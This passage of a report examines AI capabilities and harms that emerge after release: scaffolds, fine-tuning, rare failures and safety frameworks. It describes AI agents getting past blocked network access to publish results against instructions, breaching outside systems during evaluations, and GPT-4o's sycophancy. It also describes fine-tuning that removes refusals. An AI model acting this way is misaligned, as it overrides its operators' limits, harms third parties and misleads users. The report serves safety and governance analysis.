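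With this method, a stronger model released next year could also improve a model released today by writing a scaffold for it. Someone with access to the stronger model could usually use it directly, but might prefer the older one if it were much cheaper or had weaker safeguards.

### Gains from changing the test

Other large improvements reflect how a model was tested rather than what users could do with it. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of simple games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly at them. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from the visible record. When that record became too long, the scaffold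 deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure, so the changes took the model from looking far below human level to looking fairly close to it.

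OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of a newer model point in the same direction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results from September 2026 on games that are not public. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes down. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations in the way OpenAI designed.

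These are the best results from each harness, at slightly different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, well above its best result with the standard one. The higher scores did not come from a larger budget, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

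Astra did not become more capable between the two tests, and no user discovered anything. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare companies fairly, and the lower score is the right one for that purpose, but a developer who wants to know what customers will be able to do needs the higher score. OpenAI was already using both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so its customers had a more capable system than its benchmark score indicated.

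Mixing results from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the other 37 points came from changing the harness.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

A test with a fixed budget can fail to show what a model could do with a larger one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 difficult problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none.

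Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, up from two in the first run. The solutions to the three additional problems cost from $363 to $1,384 each, all above the original limit. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first run. We can't say how much of the increase in solved problems came from the larger budgets, because the scaffold and the number of attempts also varied.

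The results also show that one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Astra solved two of the additional problems in only one of three attempts. If its true chance of solving a problem were one in three, a single attempt would fail two-thirds of the time, and five attempts would all fail about 13% of the time. Epoch AI made two to five attempts at most of the problems that Astra never solved, so Astra may still be able to solve some of them.

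The model had not yet been released, so this is another case in which the testers changed the conditions. But users can do the same after release, and someone willing to spend more than the testers may find abilities they missed. According to Epoch AI, the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by late October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI, so it doesn't measure growth in Astra.

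### When scaffolds add nothing or do harm

More elaborate software does not reliably help. In METR's experiments, two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. Land found that his system did worse when he gave models detailed instructions on how to reason or asked them to revise earlier answers repeatedly, because the attempts became too similar. Yet Poetiq's scaffold, which is based on repeated revision, added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score.

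*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

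On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The same change raised GPT-5.5's score by less than two points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about six, and both gains could be due to chance. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 22.6% when it had to plan first, 23 points below its best result.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions this was wrong for the Claude models, since the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus. The exact sizes are uncertain because a software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs. The 28-point gap excludes the affected attempts, and it shrinks to 14 if they count as failures. ReAct also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so its structure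 was not the only difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, partly to control costs, and the gaps might be different with it on.

A developer who tests a model with only one scaffold therefore cannot tell whether the result is close to the best that users will achieve. Testing with a second scaffold may reveal a large difference in performance or none, and the finding for one company's model may not hold for another's.

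### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is in effect a new model. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone fine-tune them, and others offer fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights.

The gains can be large but depend on the scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four fine-tuned programming models on real software faults, using four scaffolds. Fine-tuning raised the share of faults one model fixed from 25.2% to 49.7% with OpenHands, the scaffold its developers had trained it on, but only from 14.0% to 20.4% with mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold unfamiliar to the model.

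Another model fell from 52.6% with OpenHands to 8.4% with OpenCode, which could not read the format of the model's commands. This was the only one of the 16 results in which a fine-tuned model did worse than the original. On unfamiliar scaffolds, fine-tuning usually still helped, but by less than its headline score suggested. Someone who tested a fine-tuned model only on such a scaffold would therefore badly underestimate it.

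Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on records of 576 successful repairs, including both the planning and the work. Its performance improved even on scaffolds that were not used in training. A few hundred good examples can apparently be enough to add a skill that transfers to new scaffolds.

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training alters the weights that produce those refusals. Some people remove the refusals on purpose, using examples in which the model complies. Others weaken them by accident, since even harmless examples can make a model more willing to do whatever it is told. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the examples and test the result, but it has no such control over weights that people have downloaded. Removing refusals gives users access to dangerous abilities that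 the model already had, and that the refusals had perhaps hidden from testers too.

### New capability or missed capability?

The distinction between late onset and late detection also applies to AI capabilities. A capability discovered after release is new if it depends on something that came later, such as a better tool, a new scaffold, or further training. If testers could have found it on the day of release with the methods available then, they missed it.

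GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to play the ARC-AGI-3 games is the clearest case of a missed capability, because the two settings already existed in OpenAI's products. By contrast, a skill that users add by fine-tuning is new, and so is a gain from a scaffold written by a stronger model that did not exist when the weaker one came out.

Land's system is harder to classify. It used only models and methods that were already available, so a developer could in principle have built it before release. But Land had spent several months developing the scaffold on earlier models, and no developer can put that much work into every task that might matter. Once a scaffold is public, as Poetiq's is, testers have less excuse for leaving it out when they test the next model.

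A newer model's success sometimes prompts people to re-examine an older one. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results by Astra, an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said that Claude Fable, which was already public, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Fable had a generic prompt and no internet access. If this is right, a released model already had the ability and nobody had tried to use it. However, the claim comes from a competitor, and nobody has published a like-for-like comparison. Problems are also easier to solve once another model has shown that they can be solved.

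Better testing can reduce the number of missed capabilities. Testers can use the settings that customers will have, try several scaffolds, repeat failed attempts and raise the budget to see whether the score is still climbing. Testing before release cannot measure the effect of a method that does not exist yet, so developers have to test the model again later or leave a safety margin.

The evidence for choosing the size of that margin is poor. In an unfinished analysis for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment group, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly the kind of improvements Davidson and colleagues studied accumulate. They produced only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. In particular, nobody knew how well different methods combine. Two methods that each have the same effect as ten times the training compute might together have the effect of a hundred times,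 or hardly more than ten if both correct the same mistakes. The later experiments compare different set-ups at about the same time, so they show how much two results for one model can differ, but not how fast users close the gap after a release.

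## Which AI harms appear only with long or wide use?

A model can also start to cause harm after release without becoming more capable. Some failures are so rare that testers never see them, yet they happen every day once millions of people use the model. Others develop only over a long conversation or task, or under conditions testers did not reproduce, such as heavy traffic.

### Failures too rare for the tests

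Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. If the developer tests it on 10,000 queries, the chance of seeing even one dangerous answer is about 1%. If users then send 100 million queries, they will get about 100 dangerous answers.

Ten thousand clean tests do set a limit on how common the failure can be. Let p be the probability of a failure on each query, and suppose that the n tests are independent. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%, since a clean result would be even less likely at any higher failure rate:

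(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. The same rule gave the 10% limit for a trial of 30 patients. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%, and at that rate 100 million queries would produce 30,000 failures. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

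Some real checks are much smaller. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that looks for errors in clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen uses of an early version and found no unsafe advice. One case had too few notes to assess, so the upper bound on the rate of unsafe advice is 3/99, or about 3%. Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, so if the tool had commented once on every visit, the audit could not have ruled out 30 unsafe comments a day, although clinicians would still have made the final decisions.

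The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will ask. If the 10,000 tests were 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and failure depended mainly on the prompt, the bound would be closer to 3/100. People who want to misuse a model look for prompts that work, so the failure rate among their queries can be far higher than in the tests.

Jones, Tong and their co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that usually gets a safe answer may get a dangerous one in a small share of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this share the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest, so they forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger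 set:

1. They measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in a small test set.
2. They take the ten highest values and convert each into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

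In experiments on whether models would help people make dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The figure was 72% for worst-query forecasts, some of which used as few as 100 queries. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But a simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

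Risk can also build up when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but they note that models in public use process billions a day. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users' requests change. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact wording of a dangerous answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. The method also works only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

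### Long conversations

A long conversation can be riskier than a short one simply because it contains more replies. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 is about 10%. Enough short tests would reveal this kind of risk.

The risk per reply may also rise as the conversation gets longer. The model's weights stay the same, but its input grows because the software sends it the earlier messages along with each new one. After 200 messages, the input is very unlike a single test question, and no number of short tests would show how the model responds to it.

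OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Testers who stopped after the first reply would miss that failure. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

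OpenAI has since estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations became 65% less frequent. It later tested safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, it reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the 65% figure combines short and long conversations, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards still weaken in longer ones.

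### Four weeks with a chatbot

Long use may also change the user. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, the usual observation window in a cancer trial. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

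On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for scores at the start. But the researchers did not control how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose month went badly could have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason, so the study cannot show that heavy use caused the harm.

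The voice results show that light use can be a poor guide to heavy use. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This advantage faded with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. A study of only light users would have made the voices look beneficial.

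Most participants were light users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. The study first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting score already included any dependence that had developed by then. Dependence that takes months to develop would have appeared after the study ended. The study gives some reason to worry about heavy use, but hardly any information about when the harm begins.

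*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. Participants chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for three weeks. Four weeks later, the researchers checked how much each group had continued the activity. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute a difference between the groups to the chatbot, but three weeks is short for a habit that could last for years.

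### Tasks that take hours or days

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Some agents now work for days, which gives them more time to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, even in limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

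In one case, OpenAI had asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on a public website, and it followed those instead. OpenAI had blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a way past the restrictions and published its work. Earlier models had given up at this point. If testers had stopped the run after half an hour, they would have seen no violation.

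A model can get past a restriction by trying repeatedly, just as it can solve a hard problem that way. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a model that made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting past the restriction at least once.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made them behave better for longer. Checking each action separately was not enough, because every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something the user would never have approved.

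OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

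Those weeks are more reassuring if they included many long runs. With no serious failures in 300 runs, for example, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of one in 100. Large samples of long tasks take a lot of running time. Developers can run tests side by side, but 10,000 week-long runs would add up to about 190 years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

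OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests generally looked good before release. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the experts' impressions.

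A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so it was likely to favour overly agreeable answers too, however many people took part. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

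OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem took about three days to recognise and five to remove. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose a very large number of people.

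This harm surfaced after release, but it was partly a case of late detection, because the tendency was there from the first day and a suitable test could have found it. The consequences also depended on what people used the model for. OpenAI admits that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. A set of test questions can become outdated as people's use of a model changes, even if the model itself stays the same.

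### When many clinicians use a tool at once

Other problems arise only when many people use a system at once. Penda Health tested a later version of its AI tool extensively before introducing it in 15 clinics on 30 January 2025. The tool reviews a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, could see the signals.

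When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the tool's answers often arrived too slowly. Korom and colleagues explain that response time rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests, which had not happened in testing. The tool also ran in the background for the other half of the clinicians, without showing them its results, so their requests added to the traffic. Penda rewrote part of the software and brought the average response time below three seconds.

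The delay mattered because a correct warning is much less useful once the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. Penda's earlier tests had shown that clinicians find it awkward to take back advice. In the first month, clinicians who could see the signals left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than those who could not. Slow responses may partly explain why the difference was so small, but Penda also didn't start coaching clinicians to use the tool until after that month, so we can't separate the effect of slow responses from that of the lack of coaching.

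Across the study's 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The slowness therefore made a useful tool less effective, and Penda could correct it within weeks because its staff were observing in the clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

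Unlike sycophancy, this problem began after the launch. A single tester could have used the tool for months without seeing it. Simulated traffic might have revealed it in an afternoon, so testing under heavier use would have helped more than testing for longer.

### Breaches that went unnoticed

Two incidents in 2026 involved long delays, but the harm did not begin late. In one, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). The agent was an internal one without a public model's usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI found no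 evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations of its models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets in sealed environments, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, the environments had internet access. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during similar tests. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. These breaches involved six runs and three models (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

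| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 18 June | April |
| Developer identified it | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached by 30 July |
| Public announcement | 24 September, by the Australian government | 30 July |

Neither case was a harm that emerged after release. The Medicare agent was not a public product. Anthropic describes safety testing as something that happens before release, and one of its three models was never meant for the public. (The other two were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. A company can go on testing a model after releasing it, so for these two the description alone does not prove that every run came first.)

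In both cases the companies detected the breaches late, much as investigators miss a liver injury when the blood test comes too late. They needed to look earlier at records they already had. Longer testing would not have revealed the breaches any sooner, and in Anthropic's case it would have meant more runs with the same faulty set-up, and perhaps more breaches. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July after noticing suspicious transcripts, and found all three incidents the next day. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, report that the company admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

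The breaches were harder to find because they were rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if Anthropic had spot-checked 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The developers also could not count on the victims to alert them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access to the Medicare portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's own warning went to a public address for security tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident for nine days.

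Albanese also criticised OpenAI for waiting until 10 September to notify the government. In September, after a separate incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour found in training, evaluation or deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email to the Australian agency, but not the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had apparently not yet found the breach in its own records.

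## How long are AI models observed before the next step?

Before a dose-escalation trial starts, investigators decide how long they will observe each patient and which results will stop the dose from rising. AI developers also introduce models in steps and test them along the way, but they rarely announce how long a step will last or what finding would prevent the next one.

### Staged release

OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 resembled dose escalation more closely than most later releases have. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months. The first, in February, had 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

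Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse and tested how credible readers found the model's text. OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it had not set the interval between versions or said what finding would stop the next release. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

A bad result could only have stopped the next version, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting also became less useful in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

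Developers now more often stage a release by limiting who can use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

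OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. When it announced the launch in September 2026, it gave selected organisations access first and promised access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon later that month, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

None of the three companies appears to have published a fixed observation period for these releases, or said what result from the first users would have stopped it from widening access. A few days with selected organisations would reveal only problems that appear quickly and are fairly common. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, even with 500 million weekly users. The first users may also be unrepresentative. For example, giving a model to security specialists looking for software flaws would reveal little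 about what happens when people ask it for personal advice every day.

### Re-testing and safety margins

Developers publish frameworks for handling severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The early versions contained something like an observation schedule, with new tests due after a fixed time or a fixed increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods).

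| Developer | Earlier rule for new tests or reports | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests every 3 months (version 1.0, September 2023), then every 6 months (version 2.0, October 2024) | A risk report every 3 to 6 months (version 3.4, July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles (first version, December 2023) | Tests before a major release or after a significant change in how people can use a model (version 2, April 2025) |
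| Google DeepMind | Tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (version 1, May 2024) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval (version 2, February 2025, and version 3, September 2025) |

Anthropic's original three-month interval between rounds of tests was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public record of policy changes that it finished one round three days late so it could improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Some of the tests had also left out basic methods, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. A longer interval may therefore produce better tests, but it also gives users twice as long to find improvements before the next round.

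The first version also included a safety margin: the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to measure this margin, and it concluded that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Even a sixfold margin would have been thin, since Epoch AI estimated that the methods Davidson and colleagues studied typically gave the same gain as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times.

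The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) requires risk reports to cover every public model and include test results, but it does not require new tests of models already in use. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it gives itself 30 days to produce this analysis after finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of accelerating AI research.

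Anthropic has also weakened its promise to halt training or deployment after a bad result. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, it commits to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a model that could largely automate AI research, and if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

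OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, ties new tests to events. For example, OpenAI tests a model again if it starts to offer fine-tuning and the earlier assessment no longer applies. That is sensible for changes OpenAI makes itself, but a scaffold built by an outside user would not trigger a new test. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. The Decoder explains that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not increase. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

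Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into an alert threshold. A model that crosses it might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests, so the alert lets the company respond early. The company can also test more often if progress speeds up. How well the alert works depends on a forecast of how quickly capabilities will grow, and Eli and Joel found too little data to estimate that rate.

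*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is a serious gap for late harms, because a developer can repeat its tests every month and still miss a harm that none of them measures, as happened with sycophancy.

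Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when writing about pausing development, and that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. The scores rate what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. All of the evaluators worked for SaferAI, and their benchmark came from an earlier proposal by one of them. They finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic's 34% score does not apply to version 3.4 of the policy.

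### Monitoring duties and reporting deadlines

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Continuing duties | Deadline for reporting an incident |
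|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the code of practice | Monitor models after release; update the report on the most capable ones at least every six months, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Review the company's framework every year; summarise risks from internal use for the state, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
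| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours |

None of these laws sets a minimum interval between one model and the next. The reporting deadlines also don't replace monitoring, because they start only when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. In the Medicare case, that was apparently eight weeks after the breach.

The EU code comes closest to dealing with capabilities that grow after release. It requires a company's safety margin to allow for improvements after the tests, and the company must revise its report if better tools or larger budgets have materially changed what the model can do. But a company can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month. When companies release models quickly, this exception could let them skip the scheduled review of an older model that many people still use.

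California's narrow definition of an incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Emotional dependence that builds up over months would not count, however many users it affected.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise little in the framework they write to comply with the law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), relays the criticism that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI also has a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and said when announcing it that the company's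 Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

### New models and slow harms

Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the leading AI model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index in September, making at least 18 changes in 31 months. A single company can also release models seven weeks apart, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

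If a harm takes six months of use to appear, then at the pace in Epoch AI's count, three or four new leading models would come out before anyone saw it in the first. By the formula for pending patients, three earlier leading models would still be under observation each time a new one came out.

If the harm instead built up evenly over the six months, a model that had been out for seven weeks would have caused only about 27% of it. A developer who treated the seven-week record as complete would underestimate the harm almost fourfold, which is the same error as counting patients as safe before their observation window ends.

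These figures are only an illustration. No study has established that AI models cause a harm that takes six months to appear, and the leading models come from several companies, so a new leader is not simply a higher dose of the last one. But the calculation shows how much slower releases would have to become. If every gap grew from seven weeks to thirteen, two new leaders would still arrive within six months. Waiting for a complete result would require a gap of six months.

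### The pauses of 2026

Under a predictive-probability rule, the trial protocol sets in advance the level of risk at which enrolment stops and the level at which it resumes. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended work several times in 2026, mostly without such a rule.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pause to its agents' breach of Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of other projects stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

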